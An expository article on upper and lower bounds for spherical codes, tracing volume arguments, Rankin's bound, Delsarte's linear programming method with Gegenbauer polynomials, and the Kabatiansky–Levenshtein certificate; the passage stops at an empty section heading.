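# Linear programming bounds on spherical codes, from Delsarte and Kabatiansky–Levenshtein to the exact limit of the method

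## Points on a sphere and the estimates from volume, before 1972

A spherical code is a finite set of points on the surface of a ball in which no two points lie closer together than some fixed angle. The basic question is how many points such a set can have. On a circle, the maximum is 360° divided by the angle, rounded down. The question is already hard on an ordinary sphere, and in high dimensions the best lower and upper estimates differ by a factor that grows exponentially with the dimension.

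The question came up independently in several fields. In 1930 the botanist Tammes asked how to spread a given number of points over a sphere so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. *The entrywise calculus and dimension-free positivity preservers* (Khare, 2026) places this problem at the origin of the subject. In communication engineering, Claude Shannon's *Probability of Error for Optimal Codes in a Gaussian Channel* (1959) treated a message of n real numbers as a point in n-dimensional space, and noise on the line as a small random push away from that point. If all messages have the same energy, their points lie on a sphere, and a receiver can tell messages apart when their points are well separated. This is where the word "code" comes from.

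Linear programming bounds are upper limits on the size of a spherical code. They originate in Philippe Delsarte's work in the 1970s. In 1978 Kabatiansky and Levenshtein used his method to prove a bound that remained the best general one in high dimensions for decades. OpenAI improved it in 2026, and in October of that year *The Rate of the Delsarte Bound for Binary Codes and Spheres* (Salmon 2026) determined exactly how far the method can go. The estimates before Delsarte use little more than the area of a piece of a sphere, and they fix the range within which all the later work takes place.

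### Definitions

The inner product ⟨x, y⟩ of two vectors of length 1 in n dimensions is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates, and it equals the cosine of the angle between them. A spherical code with threshold s is a finite set of unit vectors in which every two distinct members satisfy ⟨x, y⟩ ≤ s. If s = cos θ, this means the angle between them is at least θ. A(n, s) denotes the largest possible size of such a code. A larger s permits smaller angles, so A(n, s) never decreases as s increases.

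Manin and Marcolli (2018), in *Asymptotic bounds for spherical codes*, list two equivalent conditions that are often easier to use: the straight-line distance between any two points is at least 2 sin(θ/2), and the caps of angular radius θ/2 around the points do not overlap. A cap of radius α is the set of all points of the sphere within angle α of a centre. The condition on inner products limits them only from above, so opposite vectors, with inner product −1, satisfy it. Limiting the absolute value of the inner product is a stricter condition.

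The case s = 1/2 has the longest history. The kissing number in n dimensions is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. If the centres of the outer balls are scaled to lie at distance 1 from the centre of the middle ball, two outer balls avoid overlapping if and only if their centres are at least 1 apart. Liberti's *Mathematical programming bounds for kissing numbers* shows that this condition is equivalent to ⟨x, y⟩ ≤ 1/2, because the squared distance between unit vectors x and y is 2 − 2⟨x, y⟩. The kissing number is therefore A(n, 1/2), with a minimum angle of 60° between centres. Newton and Gregory disagreed in 1694 over whether the answer in three dimensions is 12 or 13, and Schütte and van der Waerden proved in 1952 that it is 12. Khare's survey gives exact values in only six dimensions: 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24.

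Because few exact values are known, most of the theory concerns how fast A(n, s) grows with n. The rate at threshold s is the limit of ln A(n, s) / n as n tends to infinity, measured in nats per dimension. A rate of r means that the largest code has about e^(rn) points, up to subexponential factors. Dividing by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts the rate to bits. If this limit does not exist, the lower bounds below still hold for the lower limit of the quotient, and the upper bounds for its upper limit.

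### At 90° and beyond

The problem is completely solved for angles of 90° or more, where the rate is zero. Suppose first that s is negative, and take N unit vectors whose inner products are all at most s. The squared length of their sum is N plus the inner products of all N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so it is at most N + N(N − 1)s. It cannot be negative, so N ≤ 1 + 1/|s|, a bound that does not depend on the dimension.

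At s = 0 the maximum is exactly 2n. The n coordinate axes, each taken in both directions, give 2n vectors with no inner product above 0. To show that no code is larger, we can rotate the sphere so that one code point p is at the south pole. Every other point x has ⟨x, p⟩ ≤ 0, so it lies on the equator or north of it. Dropping the vertical coordinate of two such points subtracts the product of their non-negative heights from their inner product, which therefore stays at most 0. The nonzero vectors that result, rescaled to length 1, form a code with s = 0 in dimension n − 1. Only p and the north pole, if it is in the code, project to zero, so A(n, 0) ≤ A(n − 1, 0) + 2. Since A(1, 0) = 2, it follows that A(n, 0) ≤ 2n.

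Rankin published essentially this induction in 1955, in *The Closest Packing of Spherical Caps in n Dimensions*. His theorem also shows that the maximum size of a code jumps at 90°. At angles just above 90° the maximum is n + 1, the number of corners of a regular simplex, and at exactly 90° it is 2n.

Once the angle falls below 90°, A(n, s) grows exponentially with n for any fixed s above 0, however small. This happens because of how area is distributed over a high-dimensional sphere.

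### How little a cap covers

Cut the sphere at angle x from a chosen pole. The cut is a sphere of one dimension less with radius sin x, and its area is proportional to (sin x)ⁿ⁻². Adding up the cuts from 0 to θ gives the share σ(θ) of the whole sphere that a cap of radius θ covers. Jenssen, Joos and Perkins (2018), in *On kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions*, write it as

σ(θ) = c ∫₀^θ (sin x)ⁿ⁻² dx, with c = Γ(n/2) / (√π Γ((n − 1)/2)),

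where Γ is the gamma function, the extension of the factorial, and c grows only like √n.

When n is large, (sin x)ⁿ⁻² is tiny except where x is close to 90°. Nearly all the area lies in a thin belt around the equator, and a random unit vector typically has an inner product of size about 1/√n with any fixed one. A cap that stops short of the equator misses the belt. To see how badly, multiply the integrand by cos x / cos θ, which is at least 1 for every x up to θ. The new integral is elementary and equals (sin θ)ⁿ⁻¹ / ((n − 1) cos θ). So the share falls at least as fast as (sin θ)ⁿ, up to factors of lower order, and that is in fact its true speed:

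1/σ(θ) ≈ √(2πn) · cos θ / (sin θ)ⁿ⁻¹.

A cap of radius 60° covers a quarter of the sphere in three dimensions and roughly one part in 20 million in 100 dimensions. For any radius below 90°, where the cosine s is positive, this fraction tends to zero as the dimension grows. At 90°, where s = 0, the cap is a hemisphere and covers half the sphere in every dimension.

### The greedy lower bound

Put points on the sphere one at a time, anywhere that is still allowed, until no allowed place is left. Each point rules out the cap of radius θ around itself and nothing else. When the process stops, these caps must cover the whole sphere, because an uncovered spot would be a place for one more point. If there are N points, N caps of share σ(θ) cover everything, so Nσ(θ) ≥ 1 and

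A(n, s) ≥ 1/σ(θ).

If we take the logarithm and divide by n, the square root and the cosine contribute nothing in the limit. The rate is therefore at least −ln sin θ, which is −½ ln(1 − s²).

At s = 0.5 this equals −½ ln 0.75 = 0.1438 nats per dimension, or 0.2075 bits. At s = 0.1 it equals only −½ ln 0.99 = 0.0050 nats, but an exponential with any positive rate eventually exceeds 2n. In 1,000 dimensions with s = 0.1, the greedy argument guarantees about 1,300 points, fewer than the 2,000 points where the coordinate axes meet the sphere. It does not guarantee more than 2n points until about dimension 1,100.

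Jenssen and colleagues credit the bound, in various forms, to Chabauty (1953), Shannon (in the 1959 paper on noisy channels) and Wyner (in *Capabilities of Bounded Discrepancy Decoding*, 1965). Wyner's *Random Packings and Coverings of the Unit n-Sphere* (1967) gave another proof by random coding. A simple argument of this type starts with M points chosen at random on the sphere. Any given pair is too close with probability σ(θ), so the expected number of bad pairs is below M²σ(θ)/2, which equals M/2 when M = 1/σ(θ). Removing one point from each bad pair therefore leaves more than half of the points on average, and losing a factor of 2 does not change the rate.

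So choosing points at random and removing one from each pair that is too close already achieves the guaranteed exponent. Both proofs show that codes of this size exist, but neither produces one that could be written down in, say, 500 dimensions. Later work, including that of Jenssen and colleagues, has raised the bound by a factor proportional to n, which does not change the rate.

### The same argument for binary words

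In coding theory, the covering argument gives the Gilbert–Varshamov bound. A binary code of length n is a set of strings of n zeros and ones, any two of which differ in at least d places. If no more strings can be added to the code, every string lies within d − 1 changes of some member, so the code has at least 2ⁿ/V members, where V is the number of strings within d − 1 changes of a given one. For d = δn with δ below 1/2, the bound gives a rate of 1 − H(δ) bits per place, where H(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ) is the binary entropy.

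Replacing each 0 in a binary string of length n by +1/√n and each 1 by −1/√n gives a unit vector, which is a corner of a cube inscribed in the sphere. Two strings that differ in d places become vectors with inner product 1 − 2d/n, as Manin and Marcolli set out. Every binary code is therefore a spherical code with s = 1 − 2δ, so any upper bound for spherical codes also applies to binary codes. The converse fails, since most spherical codes have points away from the corners of the cube.

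At the same angle, the guaranteed rate is lower when the points are restricted to the corners of a cube than when they can lie anywhere on the sphere. Salmon tabulates the Gilbert–Varshamov rate at δ = 0.25, which corresponds to s = 0.5, as 0.1887 bits. That is 0.1308 nats, compared with 0.1438 for the greedy argument on the whole sphere. At δ = 0.45, or s = 0.1, the binary figure converts to 0.00501 nats and the spherical one is 0.00503. The rates are close for nearly perpendicular vectors because both begin with s²/2 when s is small and first differ in the next term, which is s⁴/12 for the cube and s⁴/4 for the sphere.

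### Two upper bounds from area

In a code with minimum angle θ, the caps of radius θ/2 around the points are disjoint, so their shares of the sphere add up to at most 1. This gives the upper bound A(n, s) ≤ 1/σ(θ/2). The rate is therefore at most −ln sin(θ/2), which equals ½ ln(2/(1 − s)) because sin²(θ/2) = (1 − s)/2.

For kissing numbers the volume bound is 2ⁿ up to lower-order factors, a rate of 0.6931. Its weakness is clearest near 90°, since at s = 0 it gives a rate of 0.3466 although the true rate is zero. In high dimensions disjoint caps leave most of the sphere uncovered, and the bound does not account for this uncovered area because it counts only the area of the caps.

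Rankin's improvement comes from using larger caps and letting them overlap, as long as the overlap stays under control. The right radius is the angle β with cos β = √s. A short argument then reaches Rankin's rate with the help of the 90° case. Fix any point P of the sphere and look at the code points whose β-caps contain P. Each of them has an inner product of at least √s with P. Remove from each its component along P. For two such points x and y this subtracts ⟨x, P⟩⟨y, P⟩, which is at least √s · √s = s, from an inner product that was at most s. The remainders have inner products of at most 0, and they live in n − 1 dimensions, so there are at most 2(n − 1) of them. (If P is itself a code point, no other code point comes within β of it, because s is smaller than √s.) No point of the sphere lies in more than 2(n − 1) of the large caps, and therefore

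A(n, s) ≤ 2(n − 1)/σ(β).

The factor 2(n − 1) has no effect on the rate, which is at most −ln sin β. Since sin²β = 1 − s, this bound equals ½ ln(1/(1 − s)).

Rankin used a finer method, due to Blichfeldt. He gave each large cap a mass whose density is greatest at the centre and falls to zero at the rim, chosen so that the total density at any point of the sphere is at most 1, however many caps overlap there. The total mass is then at most the area of the sphere. For kissing numbers, his bound is asymptotically √(π/8) · n^(3/2) · 2^(n/2), which is a quarter of the bound from the cruder count and has the same exponent. C. A. Rogers had already found the exponent for kissing numbers in an unpublished manuscript, by a method that also works for general angles. Rankin learned of it after finishing his own proof and thanked Rogers in print.

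Rankin's bound is lower than the disjoint-cap bound by exactly ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.3466 nats per dimension at every threshold, and it correctly falls to zero at s = 0. The improvement also shows in small dimensions. In eight dimensions, where the kissing number is 240, disjoint caps give an upper bound of 788 and Rankin's formula gives 309. The greedy argument guarantees only 12, which shows how weak it can be in small dimensions.

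### The gap before Delsarte

The three formulas, in nats per dimension, compare as follows.

| Threshold s | Angle | Greedy lower bound | Rankin's upper bound | Disjoint caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 84.3° | 0.0050 | 0.0527 | 0.3993 |
| 0.25 | 75.5° | 0.0323 | 0.1438 | 0.4904 |
| 0.50 | 60° | 0.1438 | 0.3466 | 0.6931 |
| 0.75 | 41.4° | 0.4133 | 0.6931 | 1.0397 |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.8304 | 1.1513 | 1.4979 |

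Rankin's rate exceeds the greedy rate by ½ ln(1 + s), which is 0.2027 at s = 0.5. Up to lower-order factors, the two bounds put the kissing number in 1,000 dimensions between about 10⁶² and about 10¹⁵⁰.

At s = 0.1 the gap is only 0.0477, but the upper rate is more than ten times the lower. The ratio grows as the angle approaches 90°. For small s the greedy rate behaves like s²/2 and Rankin's like s/2, so their ratio grows like 1/s. Volume arguments did not even settle whether the true rate shrinks in proportion to s or to s². The greedy exponent has not improved since, and Salmon still lists it as the achievable rate in 2026, so all the exponential progress after Rankin has come from lowering the upper bound.

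## Delsarte's linear program, 1972 to 1977

The volume arguments place a cap around every code point and add up the areas. Philippe Delsarte's method instead uses the inner products between all pairs of code points, which must together satisfy certain inequalities. One of these, which has already appeared, is that the squared length of a sum of unit vectors cannot be negative. Delsarte found infinitely many inequalities of this kind and a systematic way to combine them into an upper bound.

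### Binary codes and association schemes

Delsarte published the method in 1972, in *Bounds for Unrestricted Codes, by Linear Programming*, and built a general theory around it in his 1973 thesis. He worked with association schemes, which statisticians had introduced for the design of experiments. Sloane, in *An Introduction to Association Schemes and Coding Theory*, defines an association scheme as a finite set whose pairs of points fall into classes that satisfy a counting condition. If x and y form a class-k pair, the number of points z that form a class-i pair with x and a class-j pair with y must depend only on i, j and k. The main example is the set of binary words of length n, where the class of a pair is the number of places in which the two words differ.

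For binary words the key inequality has a short proof. Fix a word w with exactly k ones. Give each code word the sign +1 if it shares an even number of ones with w, and −1 if it shares an odd number. Add the signs over the whole code and square the total, which gives a number that cannot be negative. Then add up these squares over all words w with k ones. Expanding the squares produces a sum over ordered pairs of code words, and the contribution of a pair depends only on the number x of places in which its two words differ. That contribution is the Krawtchouk polynomial Kₖ(x), so for every k

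Σ Kₖ(x) ≥ 0, with the sum running over all ordered pairs of code words.

The first three Krawtchouk polynomials are K₀(x) = 1, K₁(x) = n − 2x and K₂(x) = n(n − 1)/2 − 2nx + 2x². McEliece, Rodemich, Rumsey and Welch independently found the inequality for error-correcting codes, while Delsarte's version covers every association scheme.

For example, the inequality limits the size of a code whose words have length 3 and differ pairwise in at least two places. Let B₂ and B₃ be the average numbers of code words at distances 2 and 3 from a code word, so that the code has 1 + B₂ + B₃ words. Since K₁ equals 3, −1 and −3 at distances 0, 2 and 3, the inequality for k = 1 is 3 − B₂ − 3B₃ ≥ 0. Hence B₂ + B₃ ≤ 3, and the code has at most four words. The code consisting of 000, 011, 101 and 110 reaches this limit.

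"Unrestricted" in Delsarte's title means that the codes need not be linear. In a linear code, the sum of two code words modulo 2 is again a code word. The sums on the left then count the words of a second code, up to a positive factor, so they are trivially non-negative. Sloane points out that the theorem is valuable because it also holds for codes without this structure. While he was writing, McEliece's group announced an asymptotic bound for binary codes from the same method. For words that differ in at least a quarter of their places, it limits the rate to 0.355 bits, compared with 0.399 from the older Elias bound. Sloane expected the true maximum rate to equal the Gilbert–Varshamov lower bound, 0.189 bits in this case, but thought a proof was a long way off.

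### Gegenbauer polynomials

In *Spherical Codes and Designs*, Delsarte, Goethals and Seidel (1977) extended the method to the sphere. The finite theory does not apply directly, because a sphere has infinitely many points and its pairs of points fall into infinitely many classes, one for each inner product. But the proof needs only a family of polynomials whose sums over all pairs of points in a code are nonnegative.

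The simplest member is the polynomial t. The sum of ⟨x, y⟩ over all ordered pairs is the squared length of the sum of the vectors, so it is at least 0. The next member is t² − 1/n. For each unit vector x, we form the n × n table of products of its coordinates and subtract 1/n from each diagonal entry. As vectors with n² coordinates, the tables for x and y have inner product ⟨x, y⟩² − 1/n. The sum of ⟨x, y⟩² − 1/n over all ordered pairs is therefore the squared length of the sum of the tables, so it is also at least 0. This means that in any finite set of unit vectors, the average squared inner product over ordered pairs, including each vector with itself, is at least 1/n.

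The Gegenbauer polynomials G₀, G₁, G₂, … continue this sequence. Gₖ has degree k and depends on the dimension n. With the scale chosen so that Gₖ(1) = 1, the first five are

G₀(t) = 1

G₁(t) = t

G₂(t) = (nt² − 1) / (n − 1)

G₃(t) = ((n + 2)t³ − 3t) / (n − 1)

G₄(t) = ((n + 2)(n + 4)t⁴ − 6(n + 2)t² + 3) / (n² − 1),

and the rest follow from the recurrence (k + n − 2)Gₖ₊₁ = (2k + n − 2)tGₖ − kGₖ₋₁. For n = 3 they are the Legendre polynomials of classical physics.

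Their defining property is orthogonality. The inner product t of two independent random points on the sphere has a density proportional to (1 − t²)^((n−3)/2), and under this distribution the average of GⱼGₖ is zero whenever j and k differ. Any polynomial f is a unique combination f = f₀G₀ + f₁G₁ + f₂G₂ + …, and the numbers fₖ are its Gegenbauer coefficients. Because G₀ = 1, every later Gₖ averages to zero, and f₀ is therefore the average of f(⟨x, y⟩) over independent random points x and y.

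Why the sums over pairs cannot be negative is easiest to see on the circle. There Gₖ(cos φ) = cos kφ, and the school formula

cos k(a − b) = cos ka cos kb + sin ka sin kb

turns the sum of Gₖ over all pairs of points into (Σ cos ka)² + (Σ sin ka)². In higher dimensions, spherical harmonics replace the waves cos ka and sin ka. These are the homogeneous polynomials of degree k that satisfy Laplace's equation, restricted to the sphere. They form a space of some finite dimension dₖ, which is n for k = 1 and (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 for k = 2. If e₁, e₂, … is an orthonormal basis of that space, the addition formula states that

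Gₖ(⟨x, y⟩) = (1/dₖ) Σᵣ eᵣ(x)eᵣ(y).

Summing over all ordered pairs from a finite set gives (1/dₖ) Σᵣ (Σₓ eᵣ(x))², which is nonnegative because it is a sum of squares. This inequality is the spherical counterpart of Delsarte's inequality for binary words.

### Schoenberg's theorem

The addition formula implies a stronger inequality than the one for the unweighted sum. For any real weights c₁, c₂, … on the points x₁, x₂, …, the sum of cᵢcⱼGₖ(⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩) over all i and j is also a sum of squares, so it is nonnegative. Equivalently, the matrix with entries Gₖ(⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩) has no negative eigenvalues. A function f is called positive definite if the matrix with entries f(⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩) has this property for every finite choice of points on the sphere.

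Isaac Schoenberg had determined all of these functions in 1942. Pfender states his theorem in *Improved Delsarte Bounds via Extension of the Function Space*: every Gegenbauer polynomial is positive-definite, and every continuous positive-definite function on the sphere is a combination of Gegenbauer polynomials with non-negative coefficients.

Conversely, if f is positive-definite, then every coefficient fₖ is nonnegative. By a theorem of Schur, the entry-by-entry product of two matrices without negative eigenvalues also has no negative eigenvalues, so the product of f and Gₖ is positive-definite. The average of this product over random pairs is a limit of averages over finite sets, so it cannot be negative. By orthogonality, it equals fₖ times the average of Gₖ², which is positive, so fₖ ≥ 0.

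A polynomial is therefore positive-definite on the sphere exactly when all the coefficients in its Gegenbauer expansion are nonnegative.

### The bound and its proof

The theorem of Delsarte and colleagues is as follows. Let f be a polynomial with f₀ > 0 and fₖ ≥ 0 for every k ≥ 1, and suppose that f(t) ≤ 0 for every t from −1 to s. Then

A(n, s) ≤ f(1)/f₀.

For the proof, take any spherical code with threshold s, call its size N, and consider the double sum

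S = Σ f(⟨x, y⟩)

over all ordered pairs of code points, including the pairs in which x = y. We can bound S from both sides.

Expanding f in Gegenbauer polynomials gives S = f₀N² + f₁ΣG₁ + f₂ΣG₂ + …, where each ΣGₖ runs over the same ordered pairs. Every ΣGₖ is nonnegative by the addition formula, and fₖ ≥ 0 for k ≥ 1 by assumption, so dropping the terms with k ≥ 1 gives S ≥ f₀N².

The N pairs with x = y have inner product 1 and contribute Nf(1) to S. All other pairs have inner products between −1 and s, where f is at most 0, so their total contribution is at most 0. Hence S ≤ Nf(1).

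The two estimates together give f₀N² ≤ Nf(1), and since f₀ is positive, we can divide by f₀N to get N ≤ f(1)/f₀. The bound depends on the dimension only through the Gegenbauer polynomials, which determine the signs of the coefficients and the value of f₀.

For a code to meet the bound exactly, both estimates in the proof must hold with equality. So f must vanish at every inner product that occurs between distinct code points, and ΣGₖ must be zero for every k ≥ 1 with fₖ > 0. These conditions are very restrictive, but famous configurations in 8 and 24 dimensions satisfy them.

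### Why it is a linear program, and its dual

A polynomial that meets the conditions is a certificate, since it proves its bound for every possible code at once. Multiplying f by a positive constant does not change f(1)/f₀, so we may set f₀ = 1. Because Gₖ(1) = 1, finding the best certificate then means choosing numbers f₁, f₂, … that

minimise 1 + f₁ + f₂ + …

subject to fₖ ≥ 0 for every k ≥ 1, and 1 + f₁G₁(t) + f₂G₂(t) + … ≤ 0 for every t from −1 to s.

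For a fixed t the values Gₖ(t) are numbers, so the objective and all the constraints are linear in the unknown coefficients, and the problem is a linear program. The version for binary codes has the same form, and Salmon gives one definition for both. In the binary case, 1 − 2x/n replaces the inner product, Krawtchouk polynomials replace Gegenbauer polynomials, and the sign condition applies only at the values that binary words can produce.

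On the sphere, t takes infinitely many values and the degree of f has no limit, so a computation has to restrict both. Limiting the degree only removes candidates, so the best remaining one still proves a valid bound. Testing f on a finite grid needs more care, since f can rise slightly above zero between grid points. Pfender allows for this by accepting a slightly weaker bound than the computed optimum.

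Every linear program has a partner, its dual, and here the unknowns of the dual describe a code. For each inner product t, let aₜ be the number of ordered pairs of code points with that inner product, divided by N. This is the average number of code points at inner product t from a given one. Then a₁ = 1, and all the aₜ together add up to N. The dual program forgets the points and keeps only the numbers. It asks for aₜ ≥ 0, with t between −1 and s, that

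maximise 1 + Σ aₜ

subject to 1 + Σ aₜGₖ(t) ≥ 0 for every k ≥ 1.

As Liberti observes, without the last line the maximum would be infinite, because nothing would connect the numbers aₜ to the geometry of the sphere.

The value of any solution to the dual is at most the value of any certificate. Let f be a certificate with f₀ = 1. The sum Σ aₜf(t) is at most 0, since f is at most 0 at every t in question. It also equals Σ aₜ plus the terms fₖ Σ aₜGₖ(t), each of which is at least −fₖ. So Σ aₜ ≤ f₁ + f₂ + …, and adding 1 to both sides gives 1 + Σ aₜ ≤ f(1). For binary codes both programs are finite, and Sloane cites the standard theorem that their best values are then equal.

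The dual lets us prove that the method has limits. If numbers aₜ satisfy all the constraints, then no polynomial of any degree can prove a bound below 1 + Σ aₜ, even if the numbers do not come from an actual code.

### Only pairs of points

The numbers aₜ record how often each inner product occurs in a code, but not which pairs have a point in common. In *Price of SDP relaxations for spherical codes*, Glazyrin and Musin (2013) give an example of three points in which the first is at 120° from each of the other two, which are 60° apart. No three points on a circle have these angles, although three points on an ordinary sphere do. Yet the angles satisfy all of Delsarte's inequalities for the circle, because 2 cos(120°k) + cos(60°k) is at least −3/2 for every whole number k.

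Schoenberg's full matrix condition does rule out the example. At k = 3 the angles triple, to 360° for the pairs that contain the first point and 180° for the remaining pair. The first point would have to coincide with two points that are opposite each other. The 3 × 3 matrix has determinant −4, but a matrix without negative eigenvalues cannot have a negative determinant. Delsarte's inequality uses only the sum of the nine entries, which is 5, so the example satisfies it at k = 3.

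The loss appears even in small dimensions. Liberti computed bounds of 13.16 for the kissing number in three dimensions and 25.56 in four, using polynomials of degree at most 10. These round down to 13 and 25, but the true values are 12 and 24. According to Pfender, no certificate of any degree gets below 13 or 25. Later methods recover part of the missing information. In *Semidefinite Programming, Harmonic Analysis and Coding Theory*, Bachoc (2009) describes how Alexander Schrijver introduced constraints on triples of points for binary codes and how others adapted them to the sphere. These constraints require semidefinite programming, in which matrices must have no negative eigenvalues.

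### Three small certificates

For s below 0, take f(t) = t − s. It is at most 0 up to t = s, and its coefficients are f₀ = −s = |s| and f₁ = 1. Since f(1) = 1 + |s|, the bound is

A(n, s) ≤ 1 + 1/|s|.

This is the old argument about the length of the sum, rewritten as a certificate. A code meets the bound only if it is a regular simplex, in which every pair of points has inner product s. For binary words of length n, any two of which differ in at least d > n/2 places, substituting s = 1 − 2d/n gives 2d/(2d − n), which coding theorists already knew as the Plotkin bound.

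For s = 0, take f(t) = t(t + 1), which is at most 0 between −1 and 0. Solving the formula for G₂ gives t² = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n)G₂, so the coefficients are f₀ = 1/n, f₁ = 1 and f₂ = (n − 1)/n. As f(1) = 2,

A(n, 0) ≤ 2n.

Rankin needed induction on the dimension to prove this result. Distinct points in an extremal code can only have inner products that are roots of f, namely 0 and −1, as the 2n points on the coordinate axes do.

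The two certificates do not extend far above s = 0. Replacing t(t + 1) by (t − s)(t + 1) changes f₀ to 1/n − s, so the quadratic works only for s below 1/n. Delsarte and colleagues go further with the cubic (t + c)²(t − s), where c = (1 + s)/(1 + ns). It proves

A(n, s) ≤ n(1 − s)(2 + (n + 1)s) / (1 − ns²) for 0 ≤ s < 1/√n.

In 1,000 dimensions with s = 0.01 this gives an upper limit of 13,211 points, compared with exactly 2,000 at s = 0.

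The third case limits inner products from both sides. The coherence ε of a set of unit vectors is the largest absolute value of an inner product between distinct members. All these inner products lie between −ε and ε, so the proof needs f ≤ 0 only on that interval. The polynomial f(t) = t² − ε² is at most 0 there, and has f₀ = 1/n − ε², f₁ = 0 and f₂ = (n − 1)/n. If ε is below 1/√n, f₀ is positive and a set of N such vectors satisfies

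N ≤ n(1 − ε²) / (1 − nε²).

With ε = 0.01 in 1,000 dimensions the limit is 1,111 vectors, compared with the 13,211 that the cubic allows when the inner products have only an upper limit. Even at ε = 1/(2√n), half the critical value, the bound is only about 4n/3. Equality requires every pair of vectors to have inner product ε or −ε, so the lines through them all meet at the same angle. The bound is exact for the six diagonals of an icosahedron, where n = 3 and ε = 1/√5, for 28 lines in 7 dimensions with ε = 1/3, and for 276 lines in 23 dimensions with ε = 1/5.

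As ε approaches 1/√n, the denominator tends to zero and the bound becomes infinite. This happens because the average of t² over random pairs of points is 1/n, so the average of t² − ε² falls to zero at ε = 1/√n. Gauss's theorem on numerical integration gives a similar barrier for every degree. For a polynomial of degree at most 2k − 1, the average over random pairs equals a positively weighted average of its values at the k roots of Gₖ. If all these roots are at most s, then f is at most 0 at each of them, so f₀ ≤ 0 and f cannot be a certificate.

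Cubics therefore give a bound only for s below the larger root of G₂, which is 1/√n, and polynomials of degree 5 only for s below the largest root of G₃, which is √(3/(n + 2)). In 1,000 dimensions these limits are 0.032 and 0.055. For a fixed threshold such as s = 0.5, the degree has to grow with the dimension, and in 1978 Kabatiansky and Levenshtein used polynomials whose degree is proportional to n.

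## The Kabatiansky–Levenshtein bound of 1978

Proving an exponential bound at a fixed threshold requires a sequence of certificates whose degree rises with n, and a way to estimate f(1)/f₀ for all of them at once. McEliece, Rodemich, Rumsey and Welch constructed such a sequence for binary codes in *New upper bounds on the rate of a code* (1977). Kabatiansky and Levenshtein adapted the construction to the sphere in *On Bounds for Packings on a Sphere and in Space* (1978).

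### The binary bound of 1977

Let h be the binary entropy function from the Gilbert–Varshamov bound. For binary words that differ in at least a fraction δ of their places, with δ below 1/2, the 1977 theorem limits the rate to

h(½ − √(δ(1 − δ))) bits per place.

The formula depends on the largest zero of the k-th Krawtchouk polynomial, which tends to 2√(τ(1 − τ)) when distances are again written as inner products and k is a fixed fraction τ of n. The certificate works only if this zero reaches the threshold 1 − 2δ. The bound it then proves grows like the number of ways to choose k places out of n, which is about 2 to the power h(τ)n. For δ = 0.25, the zero has to reach 0.5, which happens at τ = 0.067 and gives the limit of h(0.067) = 0.355 bits.

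The same paper contains a second bound, for codes whose words all have exactly w ones. An averaging argument extends it to all codes. When a code is shifted by a random word, on average a share C(n, w)/2ⁿ of its members have w ones after the shift, where C(n, w) is the number of ways to choose w things from n. Some shift does at least as well as the average, so multiplying the constant-weight bound by 2ⁿ/C(n, w) gives a bound for every code. According to Barg (2026), in *Comments on the recent improvements of the MRRW bounds*, this bound is strictly smaller than the first for δ below about 0.273. For larger δ the two bounds coincide.

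Kabatiansky and Levenshtein submitted their paper in January 1977, two months before the binary paper appeared. Their method applies to any space symmetric enough to have a counterpart of the Gegenbauer polynomials. According to Cohn and Zhao's *Sphere packing bounds via spherical codes* (2012), Kabatiansky and Levenshtein arrived at the linear program for the sphere independently of Delsarte, Goethals and Seidel.

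They also proved its basic inequality without expanding f in Gegenbauer polynomials. They put a mass of 1 on each of the N code points and spread a mass of −N evenly over the sphere. Because f is positive-definite, the sum of f over all pairs of masses, each weighted by the product of its masses, cannot be negative. The code points contribute the double sum S of f(⟨x, y⟩), the pairs of a code point with the spread mass contribute −2N²f₀, and the spread mass paired with itself contributes N²f₀. Hence S ≥ N²f₀.

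### The certificate

The simplest way to control the sign of f is to make it a linear factor times a square, f(t) = (t − u)g(t)². This f is at most 0 for every t ≤ u, so it meets the sign condition for every threshold s ≤ u. The condition on the Gegenbauer coefficients is harder to meet, because t − u has the negative constant coefficient −u, and multiplying by it can make some of them negative. The solution is to choose g so that (t − u)g(t) has very few terms in its Gegenbauer expansion.

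Let dᵢ again be the dimension of the space of spherical harmonics of degree i. The Christoffel–Darboux kernel of degree k is the sum

K(t, u) = d₀G₀(t)G₀(u) + d₁G₁(t)G₁(u) + … + dₖGₖ(t)Gₖ(u).

Multiply it by t − u and apply the three-term recurrence to every product. Neighbouring terms cancel, and only the top of the sum survives:

(t − u)K(t, u) = M [Gₖ₊₁(t)Gₖ(u) − Gₖ(t)Gₖ₊₁(u)], where M = C(n + k − 2, k).

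Now choose u. Let xₖ be the largest zero of Gₖ. These largest zeros increase with k, and between xₖ and xₖ₊₁ the polynomial Gₖ is positive while Gₖ₊₁ is negative. Their sum is negative at xₖ and positive at xₖ₊₁, so it vanishes at some point between them. Take that point as u. Then Gₖ₊₁(u) = −Gₖ(u), and the formula becomes

(t − u)K(t, u) = M Gₖ(u) [Gₖ(t) + Gₖ₊₁(t)].

All the coefficients on the right are nonnegative. So are those of K(t, u) as a polynomial in t, because u lies beyond the zeros of G₀, …, Gₖ and these polynomials are positive there. The certificate is

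f(t) = (t − u)K(t, u)²,

which is the product of the two expressions. Both are positive-definite, and by Schur's theorem their product is too, so every Gegenbauer coefficient of f is nonnegative.

Two short computations give the bound. Since Gₖ(1) = Gₖ₊₁(1) = 1, the formula at t = 1 gives (1 − u)K(1, u) = 2M Gₖ(u), and therefore f(1) = 4M²Gₖ(u)²/(1 − u). For f₀, average M Gₖ(u)[Gₖ(t) + Gₖ₊₁(t)]K(t, u) over random pairs of points. By orthogonality Gₖ₊₁ contributes nothing, since K has degree k in t, and Gₖ meets only the last term of K. The average of Gₖ² is 1/dₖ, which cancels the factor dₖ in that term and leaves f₀ = M Gₖ(u)². Dividing,

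A(n, s) ≤ (4 / (1 − u)) · C(n + k − 2, k) for every s ≤ u.

The case k = 1 can be checked by hand. Here G₁ + G₂ vanishes at u = 1/n, the certificate is a positive multiple of (t + 1)²(t − 1/n), and the bound is 4n. The cubic of Delsarte and colleagues gives 3n + 1 at the same threshold, so the kernel does not produce the best polynomial of its degree. This loss does not affect the exponent. Levenshtein later found sharper polynomials, but Sardari and Zargar note in *New upper bounds for spherical codes and packings* (2020) that these polynomials give the same exponential rate for ball packings.

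### Degree proportional to dimension

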